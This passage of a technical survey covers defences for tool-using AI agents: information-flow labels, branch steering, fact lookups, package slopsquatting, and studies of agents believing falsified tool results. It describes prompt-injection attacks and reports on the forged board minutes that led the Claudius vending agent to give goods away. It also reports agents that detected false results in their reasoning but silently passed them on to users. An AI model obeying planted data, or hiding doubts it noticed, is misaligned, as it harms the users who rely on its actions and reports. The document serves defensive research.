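Branches change $pc$. If a plan tests a condition $p$, SPA checks the steps inside both branches under

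$$pc' = pc \sqcup \lambda(p),$$

since it cannot know in advance which branch will run. A loop over a collection $v$ works the same way, with $\lambda(v)$ in place of $\lambda(p)$. If a plan pays every invoice in a mailbox, whoever can write to the mailbox influences how many payments the agent makes, even if each payment takes its arguments from trusted records.

### Why SPA rejects the invoice plan twice

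Suppose the buyer labels its order database and supplier register as trusted and its mailbox as untrusted, and requires trusted inputs for payments. The payment tool is allowed to receive all the data, so only the integrity labels matter.

| Step | What the step depends on | Integrity of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the October invoice | The user's request and the mailbox | Untrusted |
| Extract the amount and the account | The invoice | Untrusted |
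| Fetch the order total | The user's request and the order database | Trusted |
| Compare the totals | The invoice amount and the order total | Untrusted |
| Pay | The comparison, the amount and the account | Untrusted, so SPA rejects the plan |

SPA is right to reject this plan, because the account could be a thief's. The obvious repair is to pay the account in the supplier register. The amount needs a new source as well, since a single untrusted argument is enough for a rejection. That is easy to arrange, because the payment runs only if the two totals are equal, so the plan can use the order's total. Both arguments are now trusted, but SPA still rejects the plan:

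$$I(\lambda_{\text{eff}}) = \underbrace{\text{untrusted}}_{\text{comparison}} \sqcap \underbrace{\text{trusted}}_{\text{account}} \sqcap \underbrace{\text{trusted}}_{\text{amount}} = \text{untrusted}.$$

The comparison depends on the invoice, so every step inside the branch inherits the invoice's label.

This objection has some merit, because whoever writes the invoice can still trigger a payment, for example by billing for goods that never arrived or by sending the same bill twice, even though they can no longer redirect the money. But the user asked for the payment to depend on the invoice, and SPA has no way to allow that. The rule can even favour a worse plan. A plan that paid the order total to the registered account without opening the invoice would pass, because every input is trusted and there is no branch, yet it would also pay for an order that Acme had not yet billed.

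### What the label checks cost

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on their own multi-query version, which spreads each of the 97 tasks over several user messages. This lets data planted during one message take effect during a later one. For example, a user might ask the agent on Monday to fetch Acme's invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. SPA stores Monday's values with their labels and shows Tuesday's planner only a description of them, so the invoice's account number remains untrusted. All the runs used GPT-5.4 nano, a small model.

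| Configuration | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, multi-query | Attack success, multi-query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sees the tools, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees the tools, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Abstract tools, no label checks | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Abstract tools, label checks | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

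Most of the measured protection came from writing the plan first. Without label checks, 4 of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. In all four, a quarantined model read planted text and its answer reached a tool that should have received only trusted inputs, which led to three unauthorised transfers and one password change. The label checks stopped all four. The 0.2 percent attack success rate on the multi-query version is about two runs. AgentDojo scored two travel runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected their plans, so the true rate may be zero.

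These attacks relied on planted instructions, so they are a weak test of how much protection labels add against a false value that contains no instructions, such as a thief's account number.

The loss in completed tasks is much larger than the gain in measured security. With label checks on, SPA rejected about 53 percent of the AgentDojo runs before execution, usually because the plan passed an untrusted tool return to a tool that required trusted inputs. The drop in task completion ranged from 35 percentage points on travel tasks to about 6 on banking tasks, where it was a single task. A stronger planner might avoid some rejections, but not when the task depends on outside data, as the Acme request does.

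Hiding the installed tools from the planner, as ACE does, lowered task success even further. About three quarters of those runs stopped because SPA could not match an invented tool to an installed one, and no travel task succeeded. The attack rates in these rows are low mostly because so few plans ran.

Checking an agent's actions during the run may reduce utility less than checking its plan beforehand. In *AgentArmor*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) convert the record of a step-by-step agent's actions into a dependency graph and check it before each new tool call. They report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 3 percent of the time and that utility fell by about 1 percent. But they assume that tools report their output accurately, and they used a different setup, so the figures are not directly comparable with SPA's.

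### Endorsement

To run the repaired Acme plan, the company needs a way to accept the comparison as a reason to pay. Endorsement, which raises a value's integrity label because it has passed a check, would allow this, but SPA doesn't support it yet. Girrens and Wang suggest it as future work, along with separate labels for the fields of a document and separate requirements for each argument of a tool.

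*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that can base endorsement on how many values an answer could take. FIDES plans step by step and keeps one label covering everything its planner has read. Reading an untrusted email would lower that label and could block a later payment, so FIDES stores the email in a variable that the planner can pass to tools without reading. If the planner needs information from the email, a quarantined model answers in a fixed format, such as true or false, and FIDES adds the format to the answer's label. A policy can then accept a true-or-false answer but refuse free text.

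For the Acme request, the quarantined model could report whether the totals match. A planted instruction might change its answer from "false" to "true", but could not turn it into an account number. Because the account and the amount both come from trusted records, the damage is limited to a payment that Acme should not have received yet. The approach would not work for the account number itself, which has too many possible values.

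Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With the policies enforced, it also completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* that the FIDES evaluation did not use the exception for answers with few possible values. The results therefore provide little evidence of how safe or useful that exception would be.

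An endorsement can also be too broad. If a matching total made the whole invoice trusted, the thief's account number would also become trusted. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, avoids this by tying each endorsement to one field of one action. In one example, an agent reads an error log that attackers can write to. Trusted code can extract a file path from the log, check it, and release it for use as the path of the file to edit. The same path cannot serve as a command, and nothing in the log can mark a change as approved. The decision to act needs separate authorisation.

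That separation suits the Acme plan, where SPA flagged first the arguments and then the branch. A matching total could be grounds for endorsing the amount for use in the payment's amount field, but the account would need its own check. The company would also have to authorise making the payment, perhaps with a rule that a matching invoice may trigger one payment per order.

Santos-Grueiro reports 231 safe completions and no unauthorised action in tests on 400 coding tasks. But he claims only that his system enforces the authorisations, not that the code that checks a value is good enough to justify releasing it.

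In any system with endorsement, the new label is only as reliable as the check behind it. Suppose the company endorses any account in its supplier register, and last week a forged email led a clerk to change Acme's account number to a thief's. The thief's account is now trusted, and no later step will check it. Calling Acme on a phone number already on file would have been a better basis for endorsement. A bad endorsement is in one way worse than none, because without it the system would have refused to pay.

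To make endorsements easy to find and review, Garby and colleagues let programs in LLMbda, their programming language for agents, raise a label only through an explicit `endorse` instruction. They also prove that endorsing a value's integrity leaves its confidentiality guarantee intact, so mistakenly trusting an account number cannot also expose secret data.

### One rule or a policy for each tool

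SPA applies the same rule to every tool. CaMeL labels each value with its source and permitted recipients, and has a separate policy for each tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the example of a policy that blocks emails containing private data to anyone not authorised to read it. A payment policy could require the account to come from the supplier register. It could also explicitly allow a comparison with an invoice to trigger the payment. The repaired Acme plan could then run without weakening the rules for any other tool.

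Girrens and Wang note a drawback, which is that the guarantee depends on someone having written each policy correctly and completely. Choosing policies is also hard. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their CaMeL experiments without any, because any choice would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. CaMeL also applies its policies at each call, so a plan can stop halfway, whereas SPA rejects an unsafe plan before the first step.

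Policies also reduce the number of completed tasks. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their own agent, written in LLMbda with label checks always on, did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that an agent can use label checks without losing half its completed tasks, although banking was also the task group where SPA lost the least.

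### Branch steering

A policy that lets untrusted data choose a branch allows branch steering, such as the fake cookie notice that Foerster and colleagues describe. SPA's rule would prevent the worst outcomes by refusing any sensitive action in a branch that depends on the screen. But when an agent operates a computer by sight, almost every branch depends on the screen, so the agent could do very little under this rule.

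*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 101 tasks, including bank transfers and drug dose adjustments. On the cases that ordinary agents could run, 94.4 percent of attacks succeeded against a step-by-step agent and 89.5 percent against an agent with separate planning and quarantined models. Writing the plan first blocks most planted instructions, but it gave almost no protection against these attacks.

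Their defence, COBRA, lets untrusted data determine which branch runs but limits what each branch can do. After the planner writes the program and before the agent sees any web page, another model call lists the sites and tools each branch may use and the values it may send. For Acme, the branch for a matching invoice might permit one payment request to the company's bank, containing the registered account and the order's total. If the user hasn't supplied a critical value and no authorised source can, COBRA asks the user for it during planning.

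A click has no fixed meaning, so COBRA checks the network request the click causes. It can check the details of a request only if the user has approved a description of the site's operations. Otherwise, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts, so it cannot distinguish a payment from a balance enquiry at the same bank.

No attack in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which kept 97 percent of the undefended two-model agent's performance on ordinary tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues also ran 1,312 attacks from four other benchmarks. COBRA stopped all 1,259 that fell within its threat model and still completed 79 percent of tasks under attack.

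COBRA had no successful attacks on its own benchmark, but an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that point. The result therefore shows that COBRA enforces its limits, not that it chose the right ones. A forged invoice with the correct total would still select the payment branch. The money would go to Acme's registered account, which is much better than sending it to a thief, but the agent would have paid a bill that Acme never sent.

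### Dependencies that an interpreter can miss

Label checks work only if the labels follow every influence, including influence through branches. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these. In their example, a program leaks whether a customer's bank balance exceeds a threshold, even though the policy forbids sending that information. An ordinary way of writing the Acme comparison has the same weakness:

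```
ok = True
if amount != ordered:
    ok = False
if ok:
    PaymentSender(account=registered_account, amount=ordered)
```

CaMeL's interpreter updates a variable's label only on the branch it takes. If the totals match, the line that sets `ok` to false never runs, so `ok` keeps its original trusted label. The payment then appears to depend on nothing untrusted, although the agent would not have made it if the invoice had shown a different amount. A policy that forbids payments triggered by untrusted data would allow this payment.

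An attacker who controls only the invoice cannot write the program, so they can exploit the gap only if the planner writes code with this structure. The planner is quite likely to do so by accident, since programmers often set a flag and test it later.

FIDES deliberately leaves a similar gap by not tracking secrets through branches that depend on data. LLMbda passes labels on at every step of a computation. Garby and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that this holds for all programs in the language, including code a model generates during the run, except for what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

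SPA avoids the problem by checking both branches before the plan runs and preventing either branch from changing variables outside itself. The planner therefore cannot use a flag like `ok` and has to put the payment inside the branch that depends on the invoice, where SPA rejects the payment.

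## Looking up the facts the plan depends on

A label shows where Acme's account number came from, but only Acme or its bank can settle whether the number is right. A lookup is a query to a source to check a fact the plan depends on. An agent could make dozens of lookups before paying one bill, so someone has to decide which ones are worth making and whom to ask. One workable procedure has five steps:

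1. List the facts that would change the action if they were false.
2. Rank them by the cost of an error.
3. For each fact, name the source with authority over it, meaning the person or system whose record settles the matter.
4. Reach that source by a route that the suspect document did not supply.
5. Record the answer with its time and origin.

The agent should write the list before it opens the invoice, because outside text can influence what an agent thinks is worth checking. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web over many rounds and write a report with citations. They planted pages that contained no instructions, only a made-up criterion for comparing products. Across 3,520 runs in a sandbox, this made the attacker's product the top pick in 16 to 28 percent of reports. A forged invoice could include a "verification code"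 and the address of a web page for confirming it, and an agent that made its list while reading might check the code and forget to check the account.

A list written in advance can still omit something. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an office shop run by Claudius, an agent built on the company's Claude model. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed beforehand. Claudius and its manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, were ready to go ahead. Cash had researched wholesale prices, but neither agent had checked whether the deal was legal. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

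For the ranking, a rough rule is that a lookup is worth making if

$$p \cdot d \cdot L > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the fact is false, $d$ the chance that the lookup would reveal this, $L$ the loss from acting on the false fact, and $c$ the cost of the lookup, including time spent on false alarms. Suppose Acme's bill is €20,000, one account number in a thousand is wrong, and a phone call would expose nine out of ten wrong numbers. The call then saves €18 on average, which probably covers ten minutes of a clerk's time. But $p$ is not a constant of nature. Thieves look for whatever a company leaves unchecked, so a low rate of fraud in the past is a poor reason to drop a check.

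Applied to the invoice, the procedure gives something like this:

| Fact | Cost if false | Where to look it up | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account is Acme's | The whole payment goes to a stranger | Acme, on a phone number already on file; the supplier register and a payee-name check are cheaper substitutes | Whether someone has tampered with the number on file |
| Acme issued the invoice | The buyer pays a bill it does not owe | Acme's accounts department | Whether Acme billed the right amount |
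| The order is open | The buyer pays for goods it cancelled | The order system, searched by supplier | Whether the goods arrived |
| The bill is unpaid | The buyer pays twice and has to ask for a refund | The payment ledger, searched by supplier and order | Payments made since the ledger's last update |

How the agent searches matters as much as which system it searches. If a fraudster resubmits a paid bill under a new invoice number, a ledger search for that number finds nothing and the bill looks unpaid. A search for every payment against the same order would find the earlier payment.

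A payee-name check, which banks in the UK and the euro area offer, has a similar weakness. The payer supplies a name and account number, and the bank that holds the account reports whether the name matches the account holder's. If the agent copies the name from the invoice, a thief with an account in the name of "Acme Trading Services" can print that name on the invoice and get a match. The agent should use the legal name in the supplier register instead. Even then, a match shows only who holds the account, which could be another firm with nearly the same name. An honest supplier may also fail the check because it trades under a name that its bank doesn't use.

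### Ringing the number on the invoice

Suppose the agent asks a clerk to ring Acme and confirm the account, and the clerk dials the number printed on the invoice. Someone answers and says yes. How much should this change anyone's mind? By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{forged} \mid \text{yes})} = \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{forged})} \times \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{genuine})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{forged})}.$$

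The call gets a yes whether the invoice is genuine and Acme answers, or it is forged and the forger's accomplice answers. Both probabilities in the last fraction are therefore close to 1, so the call barely changes the odds.

If the call to Acme uses a number that the buyer filed years ago, a thief would need to control Acme's phone line or the buyer's records to fake a confirmation. If thieves manage this one time in fifty, a confirmation multiplies the odds that the invoice is genuine by about fifty.

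Calling the phone number on the invoice would expose the fraud only if the thief changed the account number but forgot to change Acme's phone number. A link in the invoice is unreliable for the same reason, since the thief could have changed that too. Searching the web for Acme's phone number is somewhat better, though anyone can publish a page with a false one. The number on file also needs a record of when it was last changed, because an entry changed last week deserves as much suspicion as the invoice.

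### Packages that exist and should not

Agents that write software face this problem when they install packages, which are bundles of reusable code that a programmer downloads by name from a public registry. Python programmers mostly use PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of this in *We Have a Package for You!*, using 576,000 code samples generated with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those named by open-source models were invented. The samples contained 205,474 different invented names.

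The natural check is to look the package up in the registry, which works until an attacker registers the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes this attack, which programmers call slopsquatting. The attacker queries a model many times, collects the package names it invents, and uploads a malicious package under each. Later the same model, or a related one, recommends one of those names to someone else. The package now exists, so the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.

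Churilov repeated the measurement in April 2026 on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of their package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of those can reach users of several companies' products. The models did not search for anything, and Churilov notes that agents with retrieval might avoid the errors. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which tested eight models, some with under two billion parameters, retrieval cut the rate for Python from 24.7 to 11.5 percent, which still leaves many invented names for a later check to catch.

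Of the 2,282 package names that the five models invented, someone registered 25 within about six months. At least one of those packages carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and defenders also reserve names, so the number of attacks is unknown. At least 23 other names that the models suggest had hosted malware in the past. An existence check would therefore stop most invented packages today, but it would fail in the few cases where an attacker has registered the name.

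Lookalike names are a larger gap. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a classifier that flagged 179 package recommendations from coding models as invented or suspicious. Half of the names were missing from PyPI, and the classifier flagged the rest because their metadata looked wrong. The most frequent was `pil`, with 36 flags. Programmers import the image library Pillow under the name `PIL`, so an agent can write correct code, install `pil` to make it run, and get a different package. A suspicious score doesn't prove malice, and the paper's table marks several of the names as ambiguous.

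The same mix-up can also make good code look bad. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted some names as invented because no package had exactly that name, although programmers use those names to load real packages. His list of names that all the models invent had 26 entries of this kind. The registry results were correct for package names, but the code was using the names that load packages, which can be different.

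To install a package safely, an agent needs to know whether a package of that name exists, whether it is the one the programmer means, and whether it is fit for the job. The agent can check the registry to see whether the package exists. To confirm that it is the right package, the agent can compare the name with the installation instructions on the project's own website, as long as it didn't get the website's address from the package's registry page, which the uploader wrote. To judge whether the package is fit for the job, the agent needs to consult a list of packages that the company has reviewed, or at least search a malware database.

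A package's registration date is also worth looking up. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. A model cannot have learned about a package registered after its cutoff, so if it recommends one from memory, either the name matches by coincidence or someone registered it as a trap. The test doesn't apply to new packages that the agent found by searching, and it misses traps registered before the cutoff.

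### What a signature proves

Acme could sign its invoices digitally. It would keep a private key secret, publish a matching public key $k$, and use the private key to compute a signature $\sigma$ from the exact text $m$ of the invoice. Anyone can then run a test, $\text{Verify}(k, m, \sigma)$, which succeeds only if $\sigma$ came from the matching private key and $m$ has not changed since. If a thief alters even one digit of the account number, the test fails.

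A successful test establishes origin and integrity only if $k$ is Acme's key, so the agent has to get the key from a source that the invoice did not supply, as with the phone number. The test also succeeds if the thief supplies both the invoice and the key, or has stolen Acme's private key. Hijacking a mailbox has much the same effect, because email providers commonly sign outgoing messages on behalf of the sender's domain and will sign the thief's messages.

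The test doesn't check whether signed information is true. A clerk at Acme can mistype the amount and sign the result. An invoice that Acme signed in October still verifies in December, after the buyer has paid it. An attacker can sign a malicious package with their own valid key. Luo and colleagues point out a similar limit in citation-checking software, which can confirm that a report agrees with its sources but not that the sources are right.

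### Forged board papers at the vending machine

In late 2025 Anthropic let journalists test its shopkeeping agent, Claudius. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) is a first-hand account by Joanna Stern, who stocked the machine. Claudius set prices and took requests in the newsroom's chat channel, and a second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it. After some early giveaways, the two agents began to refuse discounts.

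Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, then showed Claudius a PDF purporting to prove that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's staff. She added invented minutes of a meeting at which the board had suspended Cash's approval authority and temporarily stopped all for-profit vending. Claudius passed this on to Cash, who accepted it after the two discussed it, and everything in the machine became free.

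Stern does not discuss which lookup would have exposed the forgery, but the corporation's existence and the board's vote would have needed separate checks. Delaware lets anyone search its company register by name, so a search could have tested whether the corporation existed. It would not have tested the vote, because a company register does not record board meetings. If Long had paid to register a real company under the right name, the search would have supported her story.

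It would have been better for the agents to ask Andon Labs, the startup that had built and set up the shop for Anthropic. Andon and Anthropic had given both agents their roles, so the two companies had authority over who could suspend Cash. The agents would have needed a contact that Andon had fixed at the start, because the minutes named people in the chat as board members, and some of those people might have falsely confirmed the suspension.

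Asking Cash was no substitute, since Cash knew about the meeting only from Claudius. Anthropic also observes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model. Anthropic and Andon suggested to The Wall Street Journal that Claudius may have lost track of its rules as its context filled up with instructions and conversations. If so, it might also have lost track of an instruction to verify board decisions. Ordinary software that blocked zero prices unless Andon confirmed them would not have had this problem.

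Anthropic's own staff had done something similar without any documents. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed that a whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. Counting the votes would have shown whether the claim was true.

### Drafting a plan and checking it against live data

Lookups did help the shop with honest errors. In the first phase of the project, Claudius tended to answer requests with a low price and an over-optimistic delivery time. Anthropic then prompted it to check both with its research tools before answering. Its quotes became more realistic, with higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic counts this change among those that helped most but gives no separate figures for its effect.

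*Optimizing LLM-based trip planning* (Zhai and Awasthi, 2025) describes a more systematic version, which Google built for a search feature that suggests travel itineraries. A Gemini model drafts a list of activities, each with a suggested duration and level of importance. The draft usually suits the user's tastes but may include a museum that will be closed when the visitor arrives. Other software then fetches current opening hours and travel times, and searches for possible replacements for activities that don't fit.

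An optimiser repairs the draft in two stages. For each small set of activities $S$, it finds the best schedule within one day and gives the set a score $q(S)$. The score is high if the schedule is feasible and close to the draft, and it is zero if no feasible schedule exists. The optimiser then chooses a set $S_i$ for each day $i$ so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i q(S_i) \quad \text{subject to } S_i \cap S_j = \varnothing \text{ for } i \neq j,$$

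so that no activity appears on two days. Solving this exactly takes too long in general. The software therefore starts from the model's draft and swaps activities between pairs of days for as long as the total score improves. In one of Google's examples, it moves a science museum from a time when the museum is closed to an earlier slot on another day.

The model's draft can also make up for weaknesses in the search results. When the request was for a weekend in New York with lesser-known museums and no crowds, search results alone led to an itinerary that included the Metropolitan Museum of Art, while the model's draft left out the famous museums. Zhai and Awasthi give only worked examples like this one and no error rates, so it is hard to know how reliable the finished itineraries are.

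The lookups in this design are part of the program, so the model cannot skip them, whereas agents that choose their own lookups sometimes do. In *Introducing Plan Validation in Copilot Studio Kit*, Leibowitz (2025) describes a tester asking an agent for parks in Colorado with a proper place to camp. In one run, the agent called a tool for live campground data. In another, it skipped that tool and described the camping from what the model had learned in training. Both answers looked right, and only the record of tool calls showed the difference. This is a practical reason to include the fifth step of the procedure and to have software, rather than the model, keep the record.

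In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues put the check later. In their travel demonstration, a classical planner writes the outline and a language-model agent makes each booking. After every booking, a monitoring module compares the result with the plan and the schedule, and the system replans if they conflict. Only a check after the booking can catch an agent that booked the wrong flight, but it comes too late to stop a payment to a thief.

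Google's planner treats the opening hours it fetches as correct. That is reasonable for a holiday, because few people gain from lying about when a museum closes and an error usually just wastes an afternoon. The Acme plan could treat the order's status the same way, since the buyer's own staff maintain it, but the account number needs to come from a source that a thief cannot edit.

### What lookups cost and give away

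A query to a registry or an internal database takes a fraction of a second. A phone call to Acme may have to wait until Monday, and commercial databases of company records often charge for access. So an agent should usually run the internal checks first and call Acme only if the invoice passes them, or if the account is new.

Lookups can also reveal the user's business to whoever answers them. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an observer could learn from an agent's web searches alone. They wrote 1,001 chains of questions, most of which require both a company's private documents and public web pages. In one example, the agent searches for news of how much a grocer's online traffic grew in 2020, and later runs a search involving the figure 15 percent. Neither search reveals much by itself, but an observer who sees both can infer that the grocer's online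 traffic grew by 15 percent, a figure from its internal files.

A second language model played the observer. It saw every search in order and nothing else, and a run counted as a leak if the observer got at least one private fact fully or partly right. The researchers tried several ways of training a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Agent | Question chains solved | Runs that leaked |
|---|---|---|
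| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| Trained only to solve the task | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Trained to solve the task and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Same, with all names removed from searches | 52.6% | 1.1% |

Training for success alone made the leaks worse, partly because the agent searched more. Telling the untrained model to be careful reduced leaks only to 25.5 percent. The agent trained for privacy searched more than the untrained one but named the company in 16.8 percent of its searches, compared with 42.9 percent for the untrained agent. The wording of a query therefore matters at least as much as the number of queries.

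The absolute rates are less certain than the comparison. On 100 of the chains, a stronger observer found leaks in 14.3 percent of the privacy-trained agent's runs, where the original observer had found 7.3 percent. A real observer might find fewer leaks, because it may see only some of the searches or see them mixed with other people's.

Most lookups for the Acme invoice reveal little, because the buyer owns the order system and the ledger, and its bank will see the payment anyway. Web searches are riskier. A search for "Acme new bank details" followed by one for "Acme insolvency" would reveal to the search provider that somebody owes Acme money and is worried about it. Failed lookups can also reveal information. As *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) recounts, the word "slopsquatting" came out of a conversation about registries' logs of requests for missing packages, which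 would show an attacker the invented names most worth registering.

An agent can avoid sending such queries by downloading the whole list and searching its own copy. This keeps the lookups private, but the copy starts going out of date immediately. In earlier versions of his study, Churilov checked package names against saved lists and wrongly counted some packages as invented because people had registered them after the lists were made.

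## Whether agents reject a false answer

Looking up Acme's account number protects the payment only if the agent notices when the answer is wrong. Several groups measured how often agents notice by letting them call ordinary tools and falsifying the results. The false results contained no instructions, so the studies tested only whether agents would believe a false claim.

### True answers replaced by false ones

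Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. They falsified only the part of each tool's output that was relevant to the answer. Among runs in which the agent received the false content, the adoption rate is the share in which that content appeared in its final answer. An agent can reasonably trust a search engine on a subject it knows nothing about, so the researchers also computed an override rate. This is the adoption rate on only the questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

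| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, for factual questions | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model, for summaries | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution, for arithmetic | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

These averages are for plausible falsehoods, which in the search test were real values that had once been correct or that people could easily confuse with the correct one, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. The researchers also tried answers to unrelated questions, such as "11" for the chancellor, and invented answers, such as a chancellor called Teslan Fengrave or an absurd date. Agents adopted the unrelated answers 12.6 percent of the time and the invented ones 36.9 percent, probably because an invented name at least looks like a name. If agents mostly check that an answer is of the right type, they will accept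 a thief's account number, because it is a real account number.

The search test was hard because another model rewrote the search results to assert the falsehood and removed the correct answer, so a second search usually returned the same falsehood. The override rate was almost the same for facts that never change (53.9 percent) as for fast-changing ones (56.1 percent), such as who holds an office, where an agent might sensibly trust five search results over its older training. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results.

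Larger models did somewhat better. On a subset of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted plausible falsehoods 48.9 to 59.3 percent of the time and had override rates of 33.3 to 40.0 percent. These figures are rough because each model attempted each question only once. The 95 percent interval for Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 13.6 to 54.5 percent.

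In the arithmetic tests, the researchers multiplied or divided every number the code printed by a factor of up to two, and in half the problems they also reversed its sign. The GPT models could solve 85 to 94 percent of the problems unaided, yet they gave the false result on 49 to 60 percent of those problems. Across all models, the adoption rate was 14.7 percent when the sign was reversed and 56.3 percent when it was not.

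Six models adopted a wrong result 40.2 percent of the time when it came from the code tool, but only 1.8 percent of the time when the same result came from the user's message. The source may not explain the whole gap, because the two set-ups differed in other ways, and the prompt for the code tool told the agent to use the tool. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a model that catches a user's mistakes will also catch a tool's.

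Errors add up when a task needs several tools, as the Acme plan does. Yang and colleagues gave six models 54 problems that required looking up a literary fact and then using it in a calculation. With true returns, the models got more than 98 percent right. When both returns were false, accuracy fell to 19.8 percent with web search and 26.2 percent with the summarising model. That is roughly what one would expect if the agent accepted each falsehood independently. In the search version it adopted 62.6 percent of the false facts and 52.7 percent of the false calculations, and

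$$(1 - 0.626) \times (1 - 0.527) \approx 0.18.$$

### Doubts that never reach the user

Few of these agents told the user that anything was wrong. In the search and code tests, 4.2 percent of the final answers that contained a falsehood also contained a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, gave most of those warnings, and without it the figure was 1.5 percent.

A model that writes down the correct answer and then reports the tool's false one has detected the error and failed to act on it. Yang and colleagues found this in two Qwen models whose full reasoning is available. In runs that ended in a false arithmetic result, the reasoning mentioned the correct number 73 and 64 percent of the time. It mentioned a conflict 88 and 96 percent of the time, but those figures are a little high because they count remarks about rounding or formatting.

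Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, found something similar in an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. The more words of uncertainty the model used in its first step, the more likely it was to fail. A company therefore can't rely on an agent's expressions of doubt as a safeguard. The agent would need to report conflicts in a form that software can read, and the software would need to stop the payment when it receives such a report.

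A model's internal activations may provide better signals. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models, recorded just after a calculation came back. The classifiers separated false results from true ones almost perfectly, even among results the models went on to accept. Using this to correct the models was harder. The researchers shifted the activations in the direction associated with false returns. A mild shift cut Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58 to 45 percent and raised its accuracy from 23 to 29 percent, but the strongest shift reduced its accuracy on true returns from 100 to 10 percent.

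### When a tool does worse than no tool

An agent that believes a false result from a tool may still do better with the tool than without it, if the tool is usually right. Testing this requires knowing how the agent performs without any information. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent's loop, prompt and available actions the same and varied only whether each call returned true evidence, false evidence or nothing useful. Their main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

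| Agent and task | True feedback | No feedback | False feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B writing a plan first, HotpotQA (F1) | 47.8 | 16.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, checking factual claims (accuracy) | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, word problems with a calculator (accuracy) | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

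In every row, the agent did worse with false feedback than with none. Zhang and colleagues call this value inversion. How reliable a tool must be to avoid it depends on the three scores. If $C$, $N$ and $F$ are the scores with true, no and false feedback, and the tool is truthful on a share $r$ of tasks, then using it pays on average when

$$rC + (1 - r)F > N, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r > \frac{N - F}{C - F}.$$

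The tool reliability threshold is 44 percent for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and 79 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o needs a more reliable tool because it can answer more questions correctly on its own, so a false tool result is more likely to replace a correct answer.

Writing a plan first did not help. The planning agent wrote a short plan and then entered the same step-by-step loop. A fixed program like ACE's or CaMeL's would have passed a false value along too.

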